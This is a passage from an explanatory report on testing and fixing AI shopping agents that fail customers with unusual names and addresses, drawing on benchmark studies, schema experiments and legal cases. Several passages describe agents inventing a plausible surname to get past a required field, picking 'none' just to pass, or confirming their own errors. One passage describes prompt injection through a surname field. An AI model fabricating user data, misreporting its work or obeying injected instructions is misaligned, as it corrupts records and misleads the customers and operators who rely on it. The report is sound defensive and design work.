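2. The agent receives the company's policy and a set of tools that read and change its database.
3. The two exchange messages until the customer ends the conversation.
4. A program compares the final database with the one outcome that the task's author marked as correct. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any facts the customer needed.

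In one task, a customer, Mei Patel, has entered her house number as 443 instead of 445 and wants it corrected on her account and all her orders. GPT-4o corrected the account and one of her two orders, and the conversation ended with thanks on both sides. The agent failed the database check because the other order still had the wrong address. The simulated customer contributed to the failure by asking only about the order containing a jigsaw.

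Like the database comparison in Agent-Diff, this check would catch an invented surname for Sulastri. If the shop can't store her true name, the test's author can mark an unchanged database as correct. But an agent that gave up without explanation would then pass too, unless the author also checked what it told her.

### What the invented customers have in common

GPT-4 wrote most of the code that generated the shop's 500 customers. The code combines names and addresses at random from short lists:

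| Detail | What the code produces | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Name | One of 30 first names and one of 30 surnames | People with one name or a surname of several words |
| Letters | A to Z only, as in "Muller" and "Kovacs" | People with accents, hyphens or apostrophes in their names |
| Surname length | Two to nine letters | Stephen O, and anyone with a long surname |
| Address | A number, a street, a suite, a city and a state | People with a post office box or no street name |
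| Postal code | Five digits, in one of 20 US cities | Everyone outside the United States |

The names come from many countries and include Yusuf, Daiki, Fatima and Nguyen, but they all fit the same American form. Even within the United States, the list of cities leaves out Boston, whose ZIP codes begin with zero. The code generates each ZIP code as a whole number before converting it to text, so Boston's codes would lose the leading zero and have only four digits.

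Drawing the 500 customers in the data from 900 possible full names gives about 140 pairs with the same name. The agent finds customers by email, or by first name, last name and ZIP code together, and there is only about a 5% chance that any of those pairs also shares a ZIP code. So the test would almost never show the agent confusing two people.

The airline's policy likewise requires the agent to collect a first name, last name and date of birth for every passenger. The tools and the simulated customers both assume that everyone has a surname, so an agent could pass every task and still fail Sulastri. τ-bench does reveal some invented values. GPT-4o made an average of 0.46 calls per shop task with a nonexistent identifier, but the database can reject those identifiers, whereas it can't reject a false surname.

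A successor, Sierra's *tau3-bench* (2026), has 375 tasks in four areas, including telecoms and banking. A team should inspect the benchmark's customer records in the same way before relying on a score.

Adding Sulastri to such a test takes only a few lines, but her instructions must say that she has no surname. Otherwise, the model playing her may invent one, such as "Wijaya", when the agent asks. The agent would then copy it from the conversation, and anyone tracing the entry would wrongly conclude it came from the customer.

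### What happened when people replaced the simulated customers

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with real people on τ-bench's shop tasks, using GPT-4o as the agent throughout. They first changed only the model that played the customer. Across all 115 tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A company that changed its simulator between tests could mistake a gap of that size for an improvement in its agent. The researchers could not rule out that Sonnet 4.5 had seen the tasks in training.

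To compare simulated customers with real people, the researchers first had GPT-4o play both agent and customer five times on each task. They sorted the tasks into six levels by the number of successes and chose three from each level. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then each played the customer in four of these 18 tasks. Most groups had about 40 people. The American groups were white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

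The last column of the table gives the average gap between the agent's success with people and with simulated customers. If *h* and *s* are those two success rates at one level of difficulty, and *w* is the share of human conversations at that level, the gap is

Σ *w* |*h* − *s*|, summing over the six levels

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
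| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The 11-point difference between the two American groups remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people over 55 it was 19 points, although only 22 AAVE speakers of that age took part. Because race and dialect varied together, the study can't show that dialect alone was the cause. The agent took the right action with wrong values in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers, 25.2% with speakers of Standard American English and 32.2% with simulated customers.

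Differences between countries were not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that the countries don't differ. With about 160 conversations per group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is roughly 11 points either way.

Simulated customers were also a poor guide to which tasks were hard. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated customer, and with only 39.0% on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Some of this is probably chance, because five runs are too few to measure a task's difficulty. An agent that completes a task 30% of the time still has about a 17% chance of failing it five times in a row.

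The causes of failure differed too. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones, and blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the human failures. But the participants were paid to follow a script and may have overlooked parts of it, whereas real customers know what they want.

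The study did not test name or address fields. The researchers replaced customers' names with codes such as "b63" and kept the American ZIP codes, so a participant in Lagos might play a customer in Philadelphia. The success rates also don't describe current agents, because GPT-4o dates from May 2024.

A further experiment suggests that changing a simulated customer's name and city is a poor substitute for recruiting real people. When the researchers gave the simulator a typical first name and a city from each country, the average gap shrank by 7.9 points for India, grew by 8.6 points for Kenya and barely changed for Nigeria.

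### Whether simulated customers are good enough

A larger study with a newer agent, GPT-5.2, found that simulated customers often made the agent's job too easy. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of the people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. Simulated customers tended to give their full name, email address and order number at once, while a person might give only a first name. If the agent never has to ask for a surname, the test can't show how it responds when a customer says she has none.

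The same study also contains evidence in favour of simulation. Its participants worked in three separate batches, and agent success differed by an average of 8.1 points between batches, compared with 9.6 points between people and GPT-4o, the simulator that matched them best. On this measure, GPT-4o predicted success almost as well as another group of people did, even though its messages were far more polite and wordy than theirs. *Lost in Simulation* does not compare groups of people with each other, so it is hard to know how much of its larger gap is ordinary variation.

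People also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check. They judged that 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures had succeeded, and that a third of those it passed had failed or only partly succeeded. Zhou, Sun and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the check, which accepts only one outcome. But a satisfied customer may not know that her record contains an invented surname, so tests of names and addresses with real people still need a database comparison.

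The main defence of simulation is *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which collected 909 conversations between 107 paid workers and nine AI assistants. When simulators had detailed profiles of the workers' knowledge and writing habits, the correlation between ratings from simulated and human conversations rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. The simulation cost less than 3% as much as human evaluation. In *DV-World* (2026), a test of agents that make charts, a simulated user reached a correlation of 0.86 with human ratings.

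These correlations support using simulators to compare assistants, but they reveal little about rare customers, because an agent that failed everyone who has only one name would barely drop in the ranking. Dou and colleagues also averaged the ratings over 27 groups of conversations. They extracted the profiles from real conversations, so a team that copied their method would need to recruit some people first.

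Researchers are making simulators more realistic. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, convert a real person's conversation into instructions that make a model behave similarly. Their simulators reproduced human success rates and types of failure on a later version of τ-bench better than other persona-based methods. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that trained simulators matched human ratings better than ones that only received instructions. But Kantharuban and Mueller train their system on English conversations and try to remove the content of each task from what it learns. It might therefore copy Sulastri's way of writing, but a tester would still have to supply her single name.

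Simulators are themselves difficult to check. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, such as approving broken work or forgetting a requirement. Three existing sets of checks detected five or six of the faults, and a fourth, adapted from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, detected none. The researchers' own checks found all ten, but this is weaker evidence because they also chose the faults. None of the ten involved a simulated customer inventing a detail about herself. *UserProxyBench* (2026) warns that a simulator can follow its instructions and still underrepresent real people's dialects and accessibility needs.

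### When to recruit people

The choice depends on what the team already knows:

| What the team wants to know | Who should play the customer |
|---|---|
| Whether the checkout accepts a blank surname | Nobody: call the tool directly |
| How often the agent invents a surname | A simulated user |
| Whether an update has brought back an old fault | A simulated user |
| How people with one name respond when asked for a surname | People with one name |
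| Which details the team has failed to consider | People from the countries the shop serves |
| Whether callers with impaired speech can place an order | Callers with impaired speech |

A simulated user with only one name, such as Sulastri, answers a question about her surname however the team told her to. Real people with one name might repeat it, give their father's name, or offer the "FNU" printed on a visa. An agent that handles "I don't have one" correctly could still store any of these answers as a surname. Once the team has heard the real answers, it can write them into the instructions for simulated users and test each answer many times.

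Similarly, Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then repeating a smaller, varied set of tasks with people. They also advise using one set of human conversations to improve a simulator and another to check it. Testing with people is most valuable where a false entry does serious harm, as with flights, medical appointments and welfare payments.

Participants should use their own details, or at least details of the same form. *Lost in Simulation* had participants from four countries, but their scripts all used American addresses. A team testing names should ask how each person's name appears on a passport, a bank card and everyday forms, since the versions may differ.

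### Finding participants and deciding how many

Recruitment websites are convenient but don't reach everyone. Seshadri and colleagues used one called Prolific, but it had few people available in Nigeria, so they asked participants to recruit others. People recruited through friends may resemble one another. A website that requires a surname or postcode at sign-up would also exclude people who don't have one, and the team needs those people for its tests. Community groups, local testers and complaints to the shop's support staff are better places to start.

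The sample sizes for test cases apply to people too, so five people with a given trait are enough to look for very common problems, and 59 are enough to look for problems with a failure rate of 5%. Comparing two groups takes far more people. With 40 people per group, *Lost in Simulation* could easily have missed a difference of several points, and halving its margin of error would take four times as many participants. Giving each person more tasks helps less than adding people, because one person's conversations tend to go wrong in similar ways.

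Pay is unlikely to be the main obstacle to testing with real people. Finding participants with an unusual trait may cost more than paying them. Dou and colleagues paid $20 an hour, and the four tasks in *Lost in Simulation* were expected to take up to 40 minutes. At that rate, paying 59 people for a session of that length would cost less than $800.

### Protecting participants' details

In *Lost in Simulation*, participants gave informed consent, could withdraw without penalty and received the same pay in every country. They used invented identities, so the study exposed few personal details, but a test of real names and addresses doesn't have that protection.

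The team should tell participants which companies will receive their details, including the company that runs the language model, and how long each will keep them. It should use a test copy of the shop's systems and collect only the data the test needs. To check how a passport divides someone's name, for example, the team needs the name lines but not the passport number or photograph. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also limits companies to the personal data they need for a stated purpose.

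After a session, the team can replace each participant's details with invented ones that break the same assumptions. Replacing them with codes such as "b63" would protect people but remove the feature under test. A one-word Javanese name should become another one-word Javanese name, and a surname with two accents should become another surname with two accents. The team can then delete the originals and give the invented details to simulated users.

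Altering a real person's details protects them less well when those details are very rare. A 35-letter Hawaiian surname may be enough to identify its owner, and a slightly altered version may still identify her. The team should invent an unrelated surname of the same length, and get her permission before publishing anything she said about her real one.

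## Repairing a mismatch and watching for the ones that were missed

Once a test has exposed a mismatch, somebody has to decide where to fix it. Changing the database takes longest but helps every program that uses it. Adding an instruction to the agent takes minutes but helps only that agent's users. The main options, from the deepest to the shallowest, are:

| Repair | What it cures | What it costs | How it can fail |
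|---|---|---|---|
| Change the system of record | Unrepresentable values | Changes to every program that reads the record | A program downstream still rejects the new entries |
| Loosen the schema | Rejections that only the schema causes | More blanks for staff to check | The database still requires a value |
| Add "none" or a free-text entry | True answers that no existing entry can express | New rules for everyone who reads the field | Agents choose "none" just to get past the field |
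| Translate values in a tested layer | Format mismatches | Upkeep for each country and company | The layer makes up an entry when no true one exists |
| Instruct the agent to ask | Details the user has but didn't give | Interruptions | The user has no such detail, or doesn't reply |
| Hand over to a person | Single cases that the software can't handle | Staff time and delay | The person has to fill in the same form |

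### Changing the system of record

The shop could make the surname column optional, or replace its two name columns with one for the full name. Either change would let it record Sulastri's name correctly. The developers should update the programs that read the record, such as the one that prints labels, before they allow orders without a surname. Otherwise her first order might crash the label program. Old records need a separate check, because changing the column doesn't show which existing surnames customers made up to get past the form.

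Finding every program that relies on a surname may take the most work. Mills (2026), in *Seeking Value*, reported on a video interview with executives from Travelport, which connects airlines with travel agencies, and its contractor Cognizant. They are using Anthropic's Claude to trace the rules in old booking software, many of which nobody wrote down, and to turn them into tests that preserve how the software behaves. Cognizant presents the interview series, and the article gives no figures on how well this works. Such tests would also preserve the rule that excludes Sulastri, so someone has to read them and decide which rules to keep.

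### Whether a stricter schema helps

Loosening a schema goes against the common advice to make schemas stricter so that agents make fewer mistakes, but the evidence for that advice is mixed.

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, gave a model the same tools, with the same rules, under three kinds of documentation: ordinary prose, a formal schema, and a schema with detailed error messages. The model had 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps to diagnose a software fault, and the researchers scored 276 runs on eight tasks.

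| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema and detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that broke the tool's input rules | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that failed when the tool ran | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Valid calls that didn't advance the task | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Share of tasks completed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The schema prevented about a third of the invalid calls, but wasted calls only fell from 6.86 to 6.75 per run because the model mostly replaced invalid calls with valid but useless ones. The model was tiny, a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, and it never completed a task. So the study is weak evidence about the agents that shops use now, and it can't show whether better error messages help a model capable of following them.

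In an earlier experiment, models chose tools more accurately with less structure. Johnson, Pain and West (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, had models write the name of every available tool followed by "yes" or "no", and a simple program then ran the chosen tools. They compared this with the models' built-in tool calling, across ten models and 6,400 trials in customer service and mental health support. Models chose exactly the right tools in 69.1% of trials with built-in tool calling and 87.5% with the yes-or-no list. Models that anyone can download improved from 58.7% to 84.8%, and the others from 79.6% to 90.2%.

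The looser format may not have caused the improvement, because the new method also separated the choice of tools from the reply to the customer, told the model to think first, and made it consider every tool in turn. The trials repeated only 32 different customer messages. More importantly for names and addresses, the tools had no fields to fill in, so the experiment measured whether a model picks the right tool, not whether it enters the right surname.

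Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, tested whether models got the values right in 300 invented restaurant orders. Four models took each order twice, once with the schema only described in their instructions and once with software forcing the output to match it. The best model, GPT-OSS 120B, always produced valid output with either method. It got 83.0% of orders entirely right without forcing and 81.3% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Forcing helped a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, more. Its valid output rose from 68.7% to 100%, and the share of orders it accepted but should have refused or queried fell from 13.3% to 8.3%.

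Forcing an agent's output into a fixed format can also stop it from acting. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) describes a company's agent that stopped calling tools when it had to answer in a fixed format, although its answers still had the right format. The software that enforced the format had blocked the tokens that begin a tool call. An agent with this fault could give Sulastri a correctly formatted delivery status without contacting the courier. The researchers fixed it by letting the model call tools first and enforcing the format in a second pass.

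Strict schemas are therefore useful when they allow a value's true form, especially with a weaker model. None of these experiments included a required field with no true answer. For such a field, a stricter schema only removes the agent's remaining ways to leave it blank.

### Adding a way to answer "none"

If the surname is optional, staff can't tell whether a blank means the customer has no surname or the agent left it out. A separate field, such as `has_no_surname`, removes the doubt. The shop can then require either a surname or "true" in that field, so a careless agent can't skip both.

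But entering "none" also means saying that the customer has no surname, which can be false. An agent that has lost track of the surname might choose "none" because the tool accepts it, so a tester should check that it came from something the customer said or from her stored profile.

Agents may also ignore such an option. In Li's restaurant test, a model could always answer that an order needed clarification. When customers ordered something that wasn't on the menu, the four models still accepted 52% of the orders with forced output and 58% without it. With forced output, GPT-OSS 120B asked for clarification on all of these orders, while the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, accepted them all.

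A free-text field suits details that vary too much for fixed fields, such as a Costa Rican address that gives directions from a landmark. A sorting machine probably can't follow those directions, but a driver can, so the shop has to make sure the courier prints them in full on the label.

### Why translation hides an unrepresentable value

A translation layer is ordinary code between the agent and the tool that converts a user's details into the form the tool accepts. Suppose a courier accepts only Hong Kong's three main areas as city names. The layer can hold a table that lists North Point under Hong Kong Island. The agent records the district as Sulastri gave it, and the layer uses the table to convert it for the courier. Unlike a model, the table returns the same result every time, and a person who knows Hong Kong can check every row.

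*Less Is More* (2026) recommends a similar division of labour for tools that analyse computer programs. Models often make mistakes in these tools' specialised query languages, so the model fills in a simple structure with known fields, and ordinary code turns that structure into a query.

The limits of this approach follow from the sets used earlier. Let *T* be the entries that are true of a user, *A* the entries the tool accepts, and *g*(*v*) the layer's output for the user's value *v*. The layer repairs the problem only if

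*g*(*v*) ∈ *A* ∩ *T*

In a format mismatch, *A* and *T* share at least one entry, which a good enough table will find. They share none when the value is unrepresentable, so the tool will either reject whatever the layer sends or store something false. If the layer fills in a missing surname by repeating "Sulastri", the order goes through, but the shop has a false record and no rejections in the log to reveal it.

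Repeating the name is acceptable only if every company that reads the record has agreed to that convention. Even then, nobody can tell Sulastri apart from a customer whose first name and surname really are the same, so the shop should also store the name as she wrote it.

A tester should give the layer a customer record with no surname and check that it returns an error if no such agreement exists. Similarly, where a mistake could endanger someone, Li advises developers to have the agent ask the customer instead of letting software repair the entry automatically. The layer should also normalise text before checking it, as SEI's *IDS01-J. Normalize strings before validating them* recommends.

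### Accepting unexpected input

The shop could leave its schema unchanged and quietly accept odd entries, for instance by treating a full stop as "no surname". An old maxim of Internet engineering supports this: "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept".

Thomson and Schinazi (2023) criticise the maxim in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413). They argue that if a program silently accepts faulty input, the sender never learns of the fault, later programs have to accept it too, and it eventually becomes an unofficial standard. In one of their examples, some widely used servers dropped a secure connection if the other program's opening message ended with an empty extension, so other developers had to know about the bug and write their software to avoid it.

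Full stops could spread among shopping agents in the same way. If one large shop accepted full stops, developers would program their agents to send them to every shop, and couriers would end up printing them on labels.

Thomson and Schinazi accept that flexibility can make a system more accessible when people supply the input, but they distinguish a specification that defines a wide range of valid entries from software that guesses what a faulty entry means. They also warn against excluding anyone by accident. A shop can follow this advice by publishing a rule that surnames may be absent and by rejecting undocumented placeholders with an explanation.

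The advice assumes that people can update the software. An airline with a decades-old booking system may have to keep a workaround, and the paper suggests documenting it and a plan to remove it. The Internet Architecture Board, which published the paper, approved it broadly but not unanimously, because some engineers doubted that the guidance applies in all situations.

### Security without rejecting O'Brien

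Security is the most serious reason for restricting characters. Some programs build a database command by pasting in whatever the user typed, with an apostrophe marking where the text ends. Given the name O'Brien, the database treats "O" as the whole name and reads "Brien" as part of the command. That only causes an error, but an attacker can put a working command after the apostrophe, such as one that deletes every customer record. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language most databases use. Rejecting apostrophes blocks one form of the attack. GitHub (2022) describes such input checks as a secondary defence, useful in case another safeguard fails.

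The main defence is a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the name and sends the name separately, so the database stores both "O'Brien" and the attacker's entry as text and never reads them as part of the command. MITRE, which maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, recommends this method. A program that has to paste text into a command can escape the apostrophe, marking it as part of the text. The catalogue entry reproduced in CVE Find's *CWE-20 Detail* uses the surname O'Reilly to show that a valid name may need escaping.

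With these defences in place, banning apostrophes adds little protection and turns away real customers. It's easier to justify a generous length limit and a ban on control characters, which send signals to a device and don't appear in names. The ban shouldn't cover every invisible character, though, because written Persian uses one to separate letters within a word.

Language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) that a model reads instructions and data as one stream of text. An attacker could enter an instruction as a surname, and a shop's agent might obey it. Banning apostrophes wouldn't prevent this, since an instruction can be written in plain letters. He also warns against blocking known phrases, because attackers can always reword them. He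 recommends using ordinary code to limit what the system can do. For example, the code could stop an agent that reads customers' names from issuing refunds without a check.

### Asking the customer and handing over

A developer can tell an agent in one sentence never to enter a name or address that the user didn't supply. Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026), in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*, tested written rules of this kind at IBM on 26 business tasks. Without rules, when their agent couldn't answer a question, it requested irrelevant identifiers or called unrelated tools. With a rule describing its limits, it declined instead, and several tasks that had failed in all three runs succeeded in all three. Overall success rose from 46.2% with no rules to 71.8% with two and 78.2% with five. The rules appear to target failures on these same tasks, so a team should expect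 smaller gains elsewhere. They also raise the cost of each task by giving the model more text to process.

A model may ignore an instruction, so IBM's system also has a check outside the model that holds sensitive actions until a person approves them. A shopping agent's software could similarly look for each name and address in the user's messages and profile, and pause if it didn't find one. This would stop "Wijaya", but it would also stop correct conversions, such as "Hong Kong" from Chinese characters, unless the developers listed them as permitted.

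Asking works when the user has the missing detail. Sulastri will answer that she has no surname, so the agent also needs to know what to do next. The shop can include that in its error message. "Surname must contain at least one letter" encourages the agent to invent one. A better message would be: "If the buyer has only one name, set `has_no_surname` to true. If you don't know, ask the buyer. Don't enter a placeholder." If the shop has no such field, the message should say that the order can't continue and how to reach someone who can help. The agents in OptionWorld corrected their requests every time they learned exactly what to fix, so a message like this would probably have a strong effect on a recent model.

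The Universal Commerce Protocol has a formal way to hand over an order. If a shop needs the buyer's approval or something its API can't collect, it sets the checkout's status to `requires_escalation`. The shop must then send a `continue_url`, a link to its own checkout page, which should preserve the order so far. An app can show the page in its own window, and Shopify's *Checkout MCP* describes a setting that opens the link in the buyer's browser automatically.

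A shop will probably label a missing surname as an error the agent can fix, which doesn't trigger this status. But UCP allows an agent to hand over in other situations too, and recommends that shops include the link in every response until the order is completed or cancelled. The developer can therefore program the agent to open the link as soon as Sulastri says she has no surname, without waiting for the shop to change the label. By default a checkout expires six hours after it begins, so the agent should tell her how long she has.

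The link helps little if it leads to a page that also requires a surname. She would have to make one up herself, although she would at least know about it when the driver arrived. The page needs to accept a single name or put her in touch with a member of staff, which the law may require in some cases, and staff need permission to override the surname requirement.

### Signals to watch after launch

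No set of tests covers every customer, so the shop also has to look for signs of mismatches it missed:

| Signal | What it may reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections by field | A rule that excludes people | An agent that guesses an acceptable value first time causes no rejection |
| Placeholder values | A compulsory field with no true answer | Null is a real surname, and the shop may itself recommend 999077 |
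| Edits after completion | A wrong entry that the customer noticed | People also move house |
| Abandoned orders | Customers the shop can't serve | Most people probably leave for other reasons, such as price |
| Complaints | Harm, in the customer's own words | Few people complain, and they may blame the courier |

The shop should break these figures down by country, because an overall rate can hide a serious problem. Suppose 500 of its 100,000 orders come from Hong Kong. If the postal code field causes a rejection in 60% of those orders and 1% of the rest, the overall rate is about 1.3%, which few people would investigate.

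A search for placeholders should cover plausible surnames as well as "N/A" and rows of zeros, because a model that invents surnames may use the same few plausible ones repeatedly. If "Wijaya" is much more common in orders from agents than in orders that Indonesian customers typed themselves, the shop should find out why. It shouldn't delete the entries automatically, since many will belong to people really called Wijaya.

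Delivery records provide further evidence. UCP has standard codes for a failed delivery attempt, an undeliverable parcel and a parcel returned to the sender. A shop can check whether these are more common when the agent changed a rejected address than when nothing was rejected. It can also check whether customers abandon orders more often when their agents get an error in a name or address field.

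The security team may be watching the same log for signs of an attack. David C recommends monitoring failed tool calls because attackers often need several attempts to succeed. Three rejected surnames in a row could come from an attacker or from Sulastri's agent, so the shop shouldn't block a customer on that evidence alone.

### Checking completed orders with customers

All these signals depend on something visibly going wrong. If the checkout accepts "Wijaya" and the driver doesn't ask for identification, there is no rejection, edit or complaint. The false name may cause trouble only months later, when Sulastri asks for a refund and has to prove who she is. Software can't find the error by inspecting the record, because "Wijaya" is a valid surname, so the shop has to ask Sulastri whether it is hers.

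It can do this for a sample of completed orders by showing customers their stored name and address as they will appear on the label and asking for corrections. The question should go directly to the customer, because if it goes to an inbox that her agent manages, the agent may confirm its own mistake. The confirmation email that UCP requires could show these details on every order, but many people won't read it closely, so the lack of a reply doesn't mean the record is right.

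The sample should include ordinary orders as well as suspicious ones. Let *W*₁ be the share of orders in which a rejection preceded the accepted entry, and *W*₂ the share of all other orders. If *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the shares of wrong records in the two groups, the overall share is

*q* = *W*₁*q*₁ + *W*₂*q*₂

Suppose 1% of orders had a rejection. The shop hears from 300 of those customers and finds 30 wrong records, so these orders add 0.01 × 10%, or 0.1%, to the overall error rate. It also hears from 300 customers whose orders had no rejection and finds no errors. Up to 3/300, or 1%, of that much larger group could still be wrong, by the rule of thumb for tests without failures. The overall rate could therefore be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.1%, and nearly all of the uncertainty comes from orders with no rejection, which a shop that checked only suspicious orders would miss.

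Customers who don't reply may differ from those who do, particularly if the question is in a language they read poorly. The shop can send the question in the language of the original request and phone some of those who don't reply.

When a customer corrects an entry, the shop has to pass the correction to the courier, the payment company and anyone else with a copy. It should also correct the profile her agent uses, or the next order will bring back the false surname.

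## Deciding who is accountable

Correcting "Wijaya" in every database doesn't settle who should pay for the parcel that Sulastri never received, or who has to change the form. Each company can blame another. The agent invented the surname, but the shop's checkout required one, and the shop may have been following a protocol that it didn't write.

Suppose a software supplier runs the shop's customer database, which is the system of record. Before the order went wrong, the parties were in these positions:

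| Party | What it knew | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sulastri | She has one name and no postal code | The invented surname, if she saw it before the order went through |
| The company that runs her agent | Her real details, the rejection and the new entry, all in its log | The agent's instructions, and a check for entries that have no source |
| The model's developer | Models tend to fill gaps with plausible values | The model's training, and the warnings it gives to companies that use the model |
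| The protocol's authors | Every shop that follows the protocol has to ask for a surname | The list of required fields and the error codes |
| The shop | Its own rules and the countries it delivers to | Its error message and its rule for people with one name |
| The database supplier | The surname column can't be empty | The column |

Only the agent company could see both Sulastri's true details and the rejection, so only it could easily tell that "Wijaya" was made up. But it couldn't make the checkout accept her real name, and the companies that could saw an ordinary order from someone with a surname.

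Which country's law applies depends on where the companies are and what their contracts specify. Many of the relevant rules are European or American, and they could apply to Sulastri in Hong Kong if the shop or the agent company were based in Europe or the United States.

### The duty to record a name correctly

The GDPR covers companies established in the European Union even when their customers live elsewhere. Article 5 requires them to take every reasonable step to keep personal data accurate, and Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected without undue delay.

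A Belgian case shows how strict the second rule can be. In 2018 a man whose name contains an "é" complained that his bank printed his name in capitals without the accent on cheques, cards and forms. The bank replied that its customer software dated from 1995 and stored names in EBCDIC, a character code IBM developed in the 1960s. Belgium's data protection authority ordered the bank to correct the name. The bank appealed, and the Brussels Court of Appeal ruled against it on 9 October 2019. The published ruling does not name the bank, but the IT publication Computable identified it as ING.

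The court rejected several arguments that a shop might also use to defend its surname field:

- The bank argued that capital letters don't need accents. The court replied that the official spelling in the population register decides what is correct, whatever the rules of grammar.
- The bank said that changing its software would take months and cost money. The court held that this didn't entitle it to disregard the customer's rights.
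- The customer left the accent out of his own email address. The court held that this didn't allow the bank to do the same.
- The bank questioned whether he had suffered any harm. The court held that he didn't need to show any.

The technical excuse was weak anyway, because the limit came from one program that the bank could replace and was already planning to replace. The bank admitted that EBCDIC had since gained accented letters, but updates to its customer software had left them out. Several readers who commented on *EBCDIC is incompatible with GDPR* (2021), a shkspr.mobi blog post about the case, made the same point about EBCDIC.

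The ruling doesn't bind courts in other countries. The customer in the case had noticed the error and asked for a correction, so the ruling doesn't settle how hard a company must look for errors that nobody has reported. This matters for Sulastri, who can't demand the removal of "Wijaya" until she knows about it.

The EU Court of Justice has taken a slightly different approach, in which accuracy depends on what a record is for. The legal publisher Lexxion describes a case about a refugee's gender in Hungary's asylum register. The court reasoned that if the register recorded gender to identify the person, the correct entry was the gender they lived as, not the one assigned at birth. By this test, a shop might defend "Sulastri Sulastri" as accurate because it gets parcels delivered, if its courier uses the same convention. "Wijaya" fails both tests, because it isn't on her identity card and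 doesn't help a driver identify her.

A shop may not be entitled to require a surname at all. In January 2025 the EU Court of Justice applied the GDPR's limit on unnecessary data to a French railway website that made customers choose "Mr" or "Ms" to buy a ticket. The court found that the railway didn't need a title to address its customers and could use a neutral greeting. A shop that can deliver to "Sulastri" would have similar trouble explaining why it needs a surname. An airline would have a better case, because it has to match the name to a passport.

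Once a company corrects a name, Article 19 of the GDPR requires it to tell everyone it has sent the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Hong Kong's privacy law requires practicable steps to keep personal data accurate and lets people request corrections, so Sulastri could rely on it against a local shop.

### Whether a surname rule can be discrimination

A rule that treats everyone alike can still be unlawful if it puts one group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. This is called indirect discrimination, or disparate impact in American law. The EU's Racial Equality Directive and Hong Kong's Race Discrimination Ordinance both prohibit it in the provision of goods and services to the public.

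A court would compare the share of each group that can comply with the rule. Suppose 30% of a shop's Javanese customers have a single name, compared with 0.1% of everyone else. Only 70% of the Javanese customers can truthfully fill in the surname field, compared with 99.9% of the others. The shop would have to justify the gap by showing that the rule serves a legitimate purpose and that no less harmful rule would achieve it. That would be difficult if its competitors deliver to people with one name.

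Most court rulings about names concern governments. In 1993 the EU Court of Justice ruled in the case of Christos Konstantinidis, a Greek masseur whose name German officials had converted into Latin letters as "Hréstos Kónstantinidés". The court held that Germany couldn't make him use a spelling that changed the pronunciation if potential clients might then confuse him with someone else, because that would be an unlawful obstacle to a Greek citizen working in Germany.

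But in 2011 the same court held that the Racial Equality Directive doesn't cover how a state spells names in official records such as marriage certificates, because such records are not a "service". A Lithuanian woman of Polish origin had brought the case to get the Polish spelling of her name. That reasoning doesn't protect shops, though how the directive applies to a shop's checkout remains largely untested in court.

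In the United States, disparate-impact claims mainly concern jobs and housing, and probably wouldn't cover an online order. Sulastri would also need evidence about who the rule excludes. Journalists could produce that evidence for Georgia's "exact match" voter rule because the state records voters' race, but a shop usually has no data on its customers' race.

### Responsibility for what an AI does

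The best-known ruling on a company's own AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told him that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. Another page on the website ruled this out for completed trips. Moffatt booked two flights at full price, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

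Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline "is responsible for all the information on its website". It saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never supplied them, so that defence failed too. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay a total of 812 Canadian dollars.

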